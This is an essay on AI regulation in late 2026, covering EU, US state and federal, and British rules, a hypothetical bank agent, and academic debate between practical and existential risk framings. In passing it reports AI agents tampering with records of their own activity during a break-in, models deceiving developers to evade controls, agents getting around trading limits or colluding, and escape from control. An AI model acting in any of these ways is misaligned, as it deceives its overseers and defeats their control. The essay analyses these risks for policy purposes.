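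The two companies replied on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations should begin in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is studying the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

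### California's second attempt

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than anything the state later adopted. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

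Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he said that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He was using the practical framing's main argument against model-level rules to reject the best-known bill of that kind in America.

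Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes no more account of where a system operates than SB 1047 did, so his objection in the veto message can't have been decisive by itself.

The duties had changed far more than the trigger. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before or when they release it, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law doesn't require an outside audit or a way to shut a model down, and it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million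 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

SB 53 also puts numbers on catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

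- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A court can use the numbers to decide whether an event was large enough without settling any argument about extinction. But they also exclude most practical harms, however large the total. If a lending model wrongly refused a million people and cost each of them $2,000, the losses would total $2 billion. They wouldn't count, because refusing loans isn't on the list and a million refusals aren't a single incident.

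SB 53 was written with loss of control in mind, but it may not cover even the clearest example so far, the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it was running a hacking test and had nothing to report. California could reply that the test was designed to provoke hacking, but not the agents' tampering with records of their own activity.

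New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, so a sector regulator with experience in banking and insurance will supervise frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers.

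### What happened to the rules on use

New York City adopted one of the first bias-testing laws. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

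In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results for only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the city left employers to judge whether a tool influences decisions enough to need an audit, and outsiders can't see how they decided. The law addresses a practical harm with a simple measurement and an existing authority, but even this combination may not produce much compliance.

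Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Users would also have had to assess each system's effects every year. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law still requires notices, reasons for adverse decisions and an opportunity for human review, but drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments.

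Workplace rules have had a similar history in California. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management because it would have required businesses to give notices even when they used innocuous tools. In 2026 the state adopted a limit on firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people when using AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

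California's SB 1047 and Colorado's first law had almost opposite targets, yet their opponents made the same complaints about cost, vagueness and lost innovation. In both states, legislators dropped the open-ended duty to prevent harm and kept duties to disclose. How much a law requires of companies seems to predict its fate in America better than which kind of risk it addresses, though two states are a small sample.

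### The White House accord and the bills that may replace it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence" with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

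The accord asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. These are all model-level concerns. Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax two weeks earlier, so a politician evidently doesn't have to accept the existential framing to adopt the controls its supporters want.

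Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a line in which the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but it will be harder to find out whether those auditors can report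 bad news.

Congress has stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, blocked releases, limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
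| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any release of an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate by a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by its Democratic sponsor |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards what Amodei and other advocates of a slowdown have asked for, because it would let the government restrict AI that improves itself. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would begin only 18 months after it became law. Only the emergency power to halt a model would begin soon enough for people who, like Christiano, expect a disaster within six months.

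None of the three would override stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters could just as easily have been thinking about electricity bills as about extinction. President Trump could also veto any bill Congress passes.

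### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do so. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government couldn't agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

Parliamentary committees have pressed the British government on both kinds of risk. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single regulator and one comprehensive AI law covering discrimination, privacy and frontier models. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. These include the lack of any legal power to examine models, demand safety evidence before release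 or stop a dangerous system. The list also covers liability and redress, and the report has a separate chapter on digital rights.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used much of the existential framing's language. He told MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. The AI Security Institute had briefed him on the danger, though it called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

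10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his main remedy, a diplomatic "Manchester Compact" that he hopes other countries will accept during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would commit them to human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the government wants this agreement before any dedicated law at home. The G20 summit is in late November 2027, so a frontier AI law that waited for it could hardly take effect before 2028.

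Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a practical measure that ministers had planned for other reasons. It makes hospitals, energy companies and data centres strengthen their defences and report serious attacks within 24 hours. The case for it got stronger in November, when someone attacked the benefits ministry's systems, apparently with AI tools.

Ministers have been adding frontier AI to this bill. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments on "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans put no obligation on AI developers. Reporting duties might fall only on the victims of an attack.

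Within two weeks, Smith (2026) raised a different complaint in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reporting that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, Britain will get its first model-level power through a law about the resilience of essential services. The power would be difficult to enforce against a company in San Francisco, because the strongest threat, exclusion from the British market, would also hurt British customers.

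### One bank, one model, many laws

To see how these laws fit together, suppose a German bank launches an AI agent in January 2027. The agent assesses consumers' loan applications and trades shares with the bank's own money. It runs on a new frontier model from a developer in California that has signed the EU's code of practice and the White House accord.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a supplier, even if it thinks of itself as only a user of AI. The bank becomes responsible for the model itself only if it retrains it heavily. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing used for the original training, far more than a bank would ordinarily use.

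| Who | Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Refrain from misleading orders | Market Abuse Regulation | July 2016 |
| Bank | Test trading algorithms, limit their orders and be able to cancel all of them at once | MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading | January 2018 |
| Bank | Explain automated refusals | General Data Protection Regulation | May 2018 |
| Bank | Manage its dependence on technology suppliers | Digital Operational Resilience Act | January 2025 |
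| Bank | Tell customers when they are dealing with AI | AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Bank | Offer human review of automated credit assessments | Second Consumer Credit Directive | 20 November 2026 |
| Bank | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, ensure human oversight and assess the effect on people's rights | AI Act, high-risk track | 2 December 2027 |
| Developer | Document the model for firms that build on it | AI Act, general-purpose track | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
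| Developer | Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | AI Act, general-purpose track | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Developer | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| Developer | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| Developer | Hire an outside auditor | White House accord (voluntary) | 31 December 2026 |

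The bank answers to BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that BaFin also oversees AI in regulated financial services under the AI Act. The developer answers to the AI Office in Brussels. This is an improvement on Britain, where no authority could yet make the developer test its model before release.

Most of the bank's duties come from laws unrelated to frontier AI, so the delay to the high-risk track leaves borrowers with some protection, though less than the AI Act promised. A consumer can already ask for an explanation and a human review. But until December 2027, no part of the AI Act requires the bank to look for bias before a customer complains.

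The wait could be much longer, because a high-risk system already in use on the start date falls under the rules only if someone significantly changes its design afterwards, according to Legal 500's article on the Omnibus. This would exempt the bank's agent, as well as one that a rival rushed out in November 2027. Developers often retire old models, so the bank will eventually have to switch its agent to a new one. If that doesn't count as a significant change in design, the bank's customers might never get the protection.

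Trading is a larger gap in the AI Act, because the high-risk list doesn't include it. The list doesn't cover loans to companies either, because its entry on creditworthiness applies only to people. The trading laws require the bank to control its agent, but they don't settle what to do about agents that learn to stop competing. The developer's required tests concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people and loss of control, so the developer could comply fully without checking whether its model would rig a share price when told to make money.

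Information about failures may also not reach the company that needs it. If the agent tried to get around the bank's trading limits, the bank might treat this as a technical fault and fix it without telling the developer. The developer, in turn, might have discovered the tendency in its own tests months earlier. The AI Act requires the developer to describe the model's limitations to firms that build on it, but a bank that reads a general description won't necessarily recognise the danger to its trading limits.

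Compensation is the weakest part. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply to software sold from 9 December 2026, cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the financial loss from being wrongly refused a loan. A rejected borrower would have to sue the bank under data protection or discrimination law. The bank would then have to recover what it could from the developer under a contract that the developer probably wrote.

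## Can the same policies address both kinds of risk?

Suppose a new rule made the German bank tell the developer whenever its agent tried to get around a trading limit. The rule would better protect investors from manipulation, and the developer would learn that its model tends to evade controls. People who fear loss of control most want to know about that tendency. Legislators could vote for the rule without agreeing on which benefit matters more. Some researchers go further and argue that the two kinds of risk were never as separate as the public dispute suggests.

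### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could destroy civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event caused by an extremely capable system that nobody can control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, which weaken society until it can't survive a shock that it would once have absorbed. Her example is set in 2040:

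1. Deepfakes and manipulative AI assistants have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made markets less stable. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into botnets.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
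4. The blackouts crash the markets and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
5. Faults in AI systems that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communications.
6. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The first two steps are practical risks, and a simple calculation shows how they could matter so much later. Suppose each service that fails causes an average of 0.5 further failures. One failure then leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, including the first. If distrust and poor security raise the average to 0.9, the total rises to 10. At an average of 1 or above, the failures continue until few services are left to fail. Kasirzadeh gives no such figures, and she says researchers still need to test her hypothesis with simulations.

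She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing Covid, a local outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. Covid supports the claim that a crisis can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He points out that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, so society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. When citizens resist surveillance, for instance, governments respond with more of it. But people who saw deepfakes ruin an election might demand new laws, sue the companies or stop believing videos. Each reaction would lower the average in the calculation above, perhaps long before it reached 1.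 Kasirzadeh's diagram does allow for temporary recoveries, but she doesn't explain in the scenario why they would never be enough. Jedlička still expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, possibly before anyone builds it.

The accumulative hypothesis gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to care about disinformation. Kasirzadeh limits it to harms that could weaken whole systems, which would exclude Ana's refused loan. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it more widely, arguing that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could also have cascading effects that end in catastrophe. Almost any campaign could make a similar claim, so its supporters need evidence that the harm does spread from one system to another.

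Some versions need no final shock. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as Jedlička summarises it, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions stop serving human interests. This kind of harm may be especially hard to regulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that regulators mostly investigate events, but this harm can develop through repeated everyday use without any single event clearly breaking a rule.

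Kasirzadeh doesn't think one policy would cover both types of risk. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. The FCA could join such a network without changing its remit much, but it would still have no power over AI training runs.

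### AI as something that makes other dangers worse

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) connect the two framings differently in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that AI could be an existential risk factor, meaning something that may not threaten humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

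They argue that AI already in use could be such a factor. An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers. Social media algorithms could spread false claims that lead people to refuse vaccines in a pandemic much worse than Covid. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under their definition. None of these outcomes requires AI to become more intelligent than people.

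Even if one kind of risk can contribute to the other, the contribution may be small. For example, training one language model emitted an estimated 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That adds to climate change, but it was less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions.

The larger problem is that they leave out most of AI's benefits, though they say openly that they aren't assessing its net effect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 1% without AI, AI-driven disinformation multiplies it by 1.2, and faster vaccine research thanks to AI multiplies it by 0.7. The chance becomes 1% × 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84%, so AI has lowered the risk of such a pandemic overall.

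This refutes any general claim that present AI raises existential risk, but there is still a case for fighting disinformation, because without it that risk would fall further, to 0.7%. The calculation supports rules aimed at particular harmful uses, since slowing all AI down would also mean losing the vaccines.

### Judging a risk, and judging the people who warn about it

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think the AI debate often confuses how likely and harmful an event would be with the politics of risk, meaning who gains power, money or attention when people discuss it. Two people who agree on a risk can still disagree about whether anyone should publicise it.

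For the first question they recommend a risk matrix, a chart that companies use to compare risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as extremely high in likelihood and lower in impact. An organisation should respond to each risk in proportion, whether by tolerating it, reducing it, transferring it to someone else or stopping the activity that causes it. They compare this to a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether its carbon-intensive business has a future, and say a sensible board would plan for both.

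Some critics think this approach concedes too much. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres connect the warnings to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future and which they trace to an ideology with roots in eugenics. On this view, even including extinction in the matrix helps the wrong people. Sætra and Danaher report the objection fairly and doubt that such critics would agree to fill in a matrix.

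The matrix also has a practical weakness. Estimates of the chance of extinction run from 0.1% to 100%, so people would put extinction in every column from "very unlikely" to "certain". The matrix can show this disagreement but can't resolve it. The underlying distinction is more useful, because it shows which complaints evidence could answer. Better tests of AI agents might change someone's mind about loss of control, but they wouldn't answer the complaint that Sam Altman has too much influence over Congress.

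### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People who can't settle these arguments may still be able to agree on a law. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that the two sides seek an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term to describe, among other things, judges who reach the same verdict by different reasoning. The paper's first example is norms for publishing AI research. One person might want caution to keep better deepfake tools from stalkers, and another to keep methods for building dangerous agents from spreading.

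They accept that such agreements can be brittle or too vague to guide anyone, and may be only a stopgap. Three popular proposals show where these problems would arise.

| Measure | What it offers people worried about present harms | What it offers people worried about extinction | What could split them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A record of who suffered harm and which product caused it | Early signs that models evade control | Whether a failure that hurt nobody counts, and who can read the report |
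| Outside audits | Tests for bias and errors in systems that affect people | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Whom the auditor examines, when, and whether a bad result blocks release |
| Whistleblower protection | Evidence of harm that a company has hidden | Warnings from inside frontier laboratories | Whether it covers conduct that is dangerous but legal |

An incident-reporting law that covers only actual harm would miss a laboratory whose agent escapes for an hour without hurting anyone, while one that covers only loss of control would miss a lender that wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Legislators can include both, as the FCA's plan to collect near-misses as well as failures suggests. Deciding what to publish is harder, because victims need public reports to claim compensation, but a detailed account of how an agent escaped might help someone repeat it. Legislators could make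 the harm public and keep the method confidential, though companies would then want to classify a great deal as method.

Audits are the least promising of the three because the word covers two different jobs. Someone auditing a hiring tool needs the employer's records of who applied and who got an interview, which don't exist until the tool is in use. Someone testing whether a model can hack a power station needs access to the model itself, ideally before release and with its safeguards switched off. Both groups could support a law requiring "independent AI audits" and then find that the regulator had money for only one kind. They would also disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Publishing it might shame an employer into fixing a hiring tool, but would be of little use for a dangerous model if the developer could release it anyway.

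Whistleblower protection is the easiest policy to agree on, since the same clause can protect an engineer who reports a biased lending model and one who reports that her employer hid a failed safety test. But if the law covers only reports of lawbreaking, the second engineer may lose her job because no law required the test. If it covers only catastrophic risks, the first engineer has no protection. A law that protects reports of either a legal breach or a serious danger to the public would cover both with little added burden.

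### Resilience or restriction

Agreement is harder when a policy reduces one risk but makes the other worse. Narayanan, the critic who gave up the distraction argument, and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor addressed this problem in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to spread. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence is imminent.

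"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, because nobody can reliably calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are among the measures it says would help however AI develops. It also favors resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI.

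They give several reasons. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so limits would have to become ever more intrusive. Limits also create single points of failure. If every bank used one of three approved models, a flaw in one model could expose a third of the banks at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. And if only a few companies have the best models, only those companies' employees can study the models closely.

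For biological weapons, resilience would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. Both measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. For cyberattacks, it would mean paying people to report security weaknesses and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their own systems.

A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Someone who wants strict rules on lending can therefore accept their whole argument.

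People who expect irreversible harm reject its starting point. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself, and that the resulting models will be able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. If one of those models permanently escaped human control, recovery would be impossible. If each of ten new models had a 1% chance of escaping this way, the chance that at least one would escape is about 10%. Faster patching and better backups would reduce the damage from ordinary attacks, but they would lower this figure only if they also made escape less likely.

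*AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions are probably right, because defenders must keep up with attackers who are improving quickly. Without negotiating, the two sides have reached an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policies despite disagreeing about the underlying theory.

Resilience is also hard to carry out, as its supporters Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, says that it needs many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and that the US government is bad at this. They add that both sides already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government has taken no concrete action. The voluntary White House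 accord hardly changes that. A weak government is more likely to manage restricting six companies than protecting thousands of hospitals, even though the restriction may be the worse policy.

### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

The conflict is clearest over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who has a model's weights, its adjustable numbers, can retrain it, remove its safeguards and use it without the developer's knowledge.

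Open weights solve some problems for financial supervisors. A bank that buys access to a closed model mostly has to trust what the supplier says about it. With an open model, the bank can run its own tests, let an independent validator examine it, and keep the same version for years to reproduce disputed decisions. The bank can also change suppliers more easily, which reduces the sector's dependence on a few companies. On this view, a sensible rule would encourage open release and regulate how banks use the models.

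People worried about loss of control see the same features as the danger. Suppose researchers discover, three months after a model's release, that it can run serious cyberattacks on its own. If the model is closed, the developer can block requests for such attacks or withdraw the model the same day. If it is open and 200,000 people have copies, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one won't install it. On this view, a developer should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing the weights, and a regulator should be able to refuse permission.

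A legislature can't adopt both rules for the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open releases to promote competition, but acknowledge that this is one of the policies that might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course.

Some people will agree with the other camp about open models. A campaigner against present harms may want to restrict open image models because they make non-consensual sexual images harder to prevent, since a ban on an app doesn't affect software on a home computer. Researchers who fear loss of control may want open weights because they can't study closed models properly.

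Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restriction mainly because it would cause only a short delay. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, and unlike nuclear weapons, AI needs no scarce material such as enriched uranium. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict encryption software and eventually gave up. Encryption then made online banking possible. The comparison is more useful for judging enforcement than danger, because encryption was mainly a defence and nobody feared that it would act by itself.

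How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. Keeping a new model's weights private for six months could prevent most of the attacks on hospitals if they need three months to fix the weaknesses that the model can find, but few if they need three years. Restriction and resilience can therefore work together against cyberattacks, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders a head start could help. A delay likewise helps prevent loss of control only if researchers use it to learn how to control the next model.

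Both sides could also consider marginal risk, which is the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This works well for a single release. If a new model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 2.5%, a regulator might accept the extra half a percentage point. But ten such releases would raise the chance to 7%. A regulator that compares each model only with the one before it could approve every step of the accumulative path that Kasirzadeh describes, so it would also need a fixed limit on total risk.

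The most workable compromise is to permit open release of models that test below a set level of ability and require approval for those above it. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach by exempting open models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. The two sides would still have to agree on the level, which would revive the dispute about how dangerous the most capable models are.

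### Competing for staff and for time

Even compatible policies may need the same staff. Suppose a regulator has ten specialists, who provide 120 months of work a year. If checking a lending model takes two months and testing a frontier model takes twelve, they can cover 60 lending models, 10 frontier models, or 30 lending models and 5 frontier models. Hiring would ease the trade-off, but the regulator would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. The two kinds of work also require partly different skills. A statistician who can find bias in loan data may not know how to test whether an agent would resist being switched off.

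Narayanan and Kapoor think several measures would help in any future, including training more specialists for government. But that training would take years, and in the meantime someone has to choose which risks to work on. Under Sætra and Danaher's principle of proportionality, the effort should match the risk, but this is hard to apply when a manager's staff disagree about the size of the risk.

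Legislators can save time by putting rules on both kinds of risk in one bill, as British ministers did when they added loss-of-control amendments to a bill on cyber security. Whether this helps the rules pass depends on how legislators who support only one half of the bill vote. Suppose that 60 out of 100 legislators support rules on lending, 60 support rules on frontier models, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then 36 support both, 48 support only one, and 16 support neither. If the 48 vote for the combined bill, it passes with 84 votes. If they vote against it, it gets 36 and fails, although each half would have passed alone.
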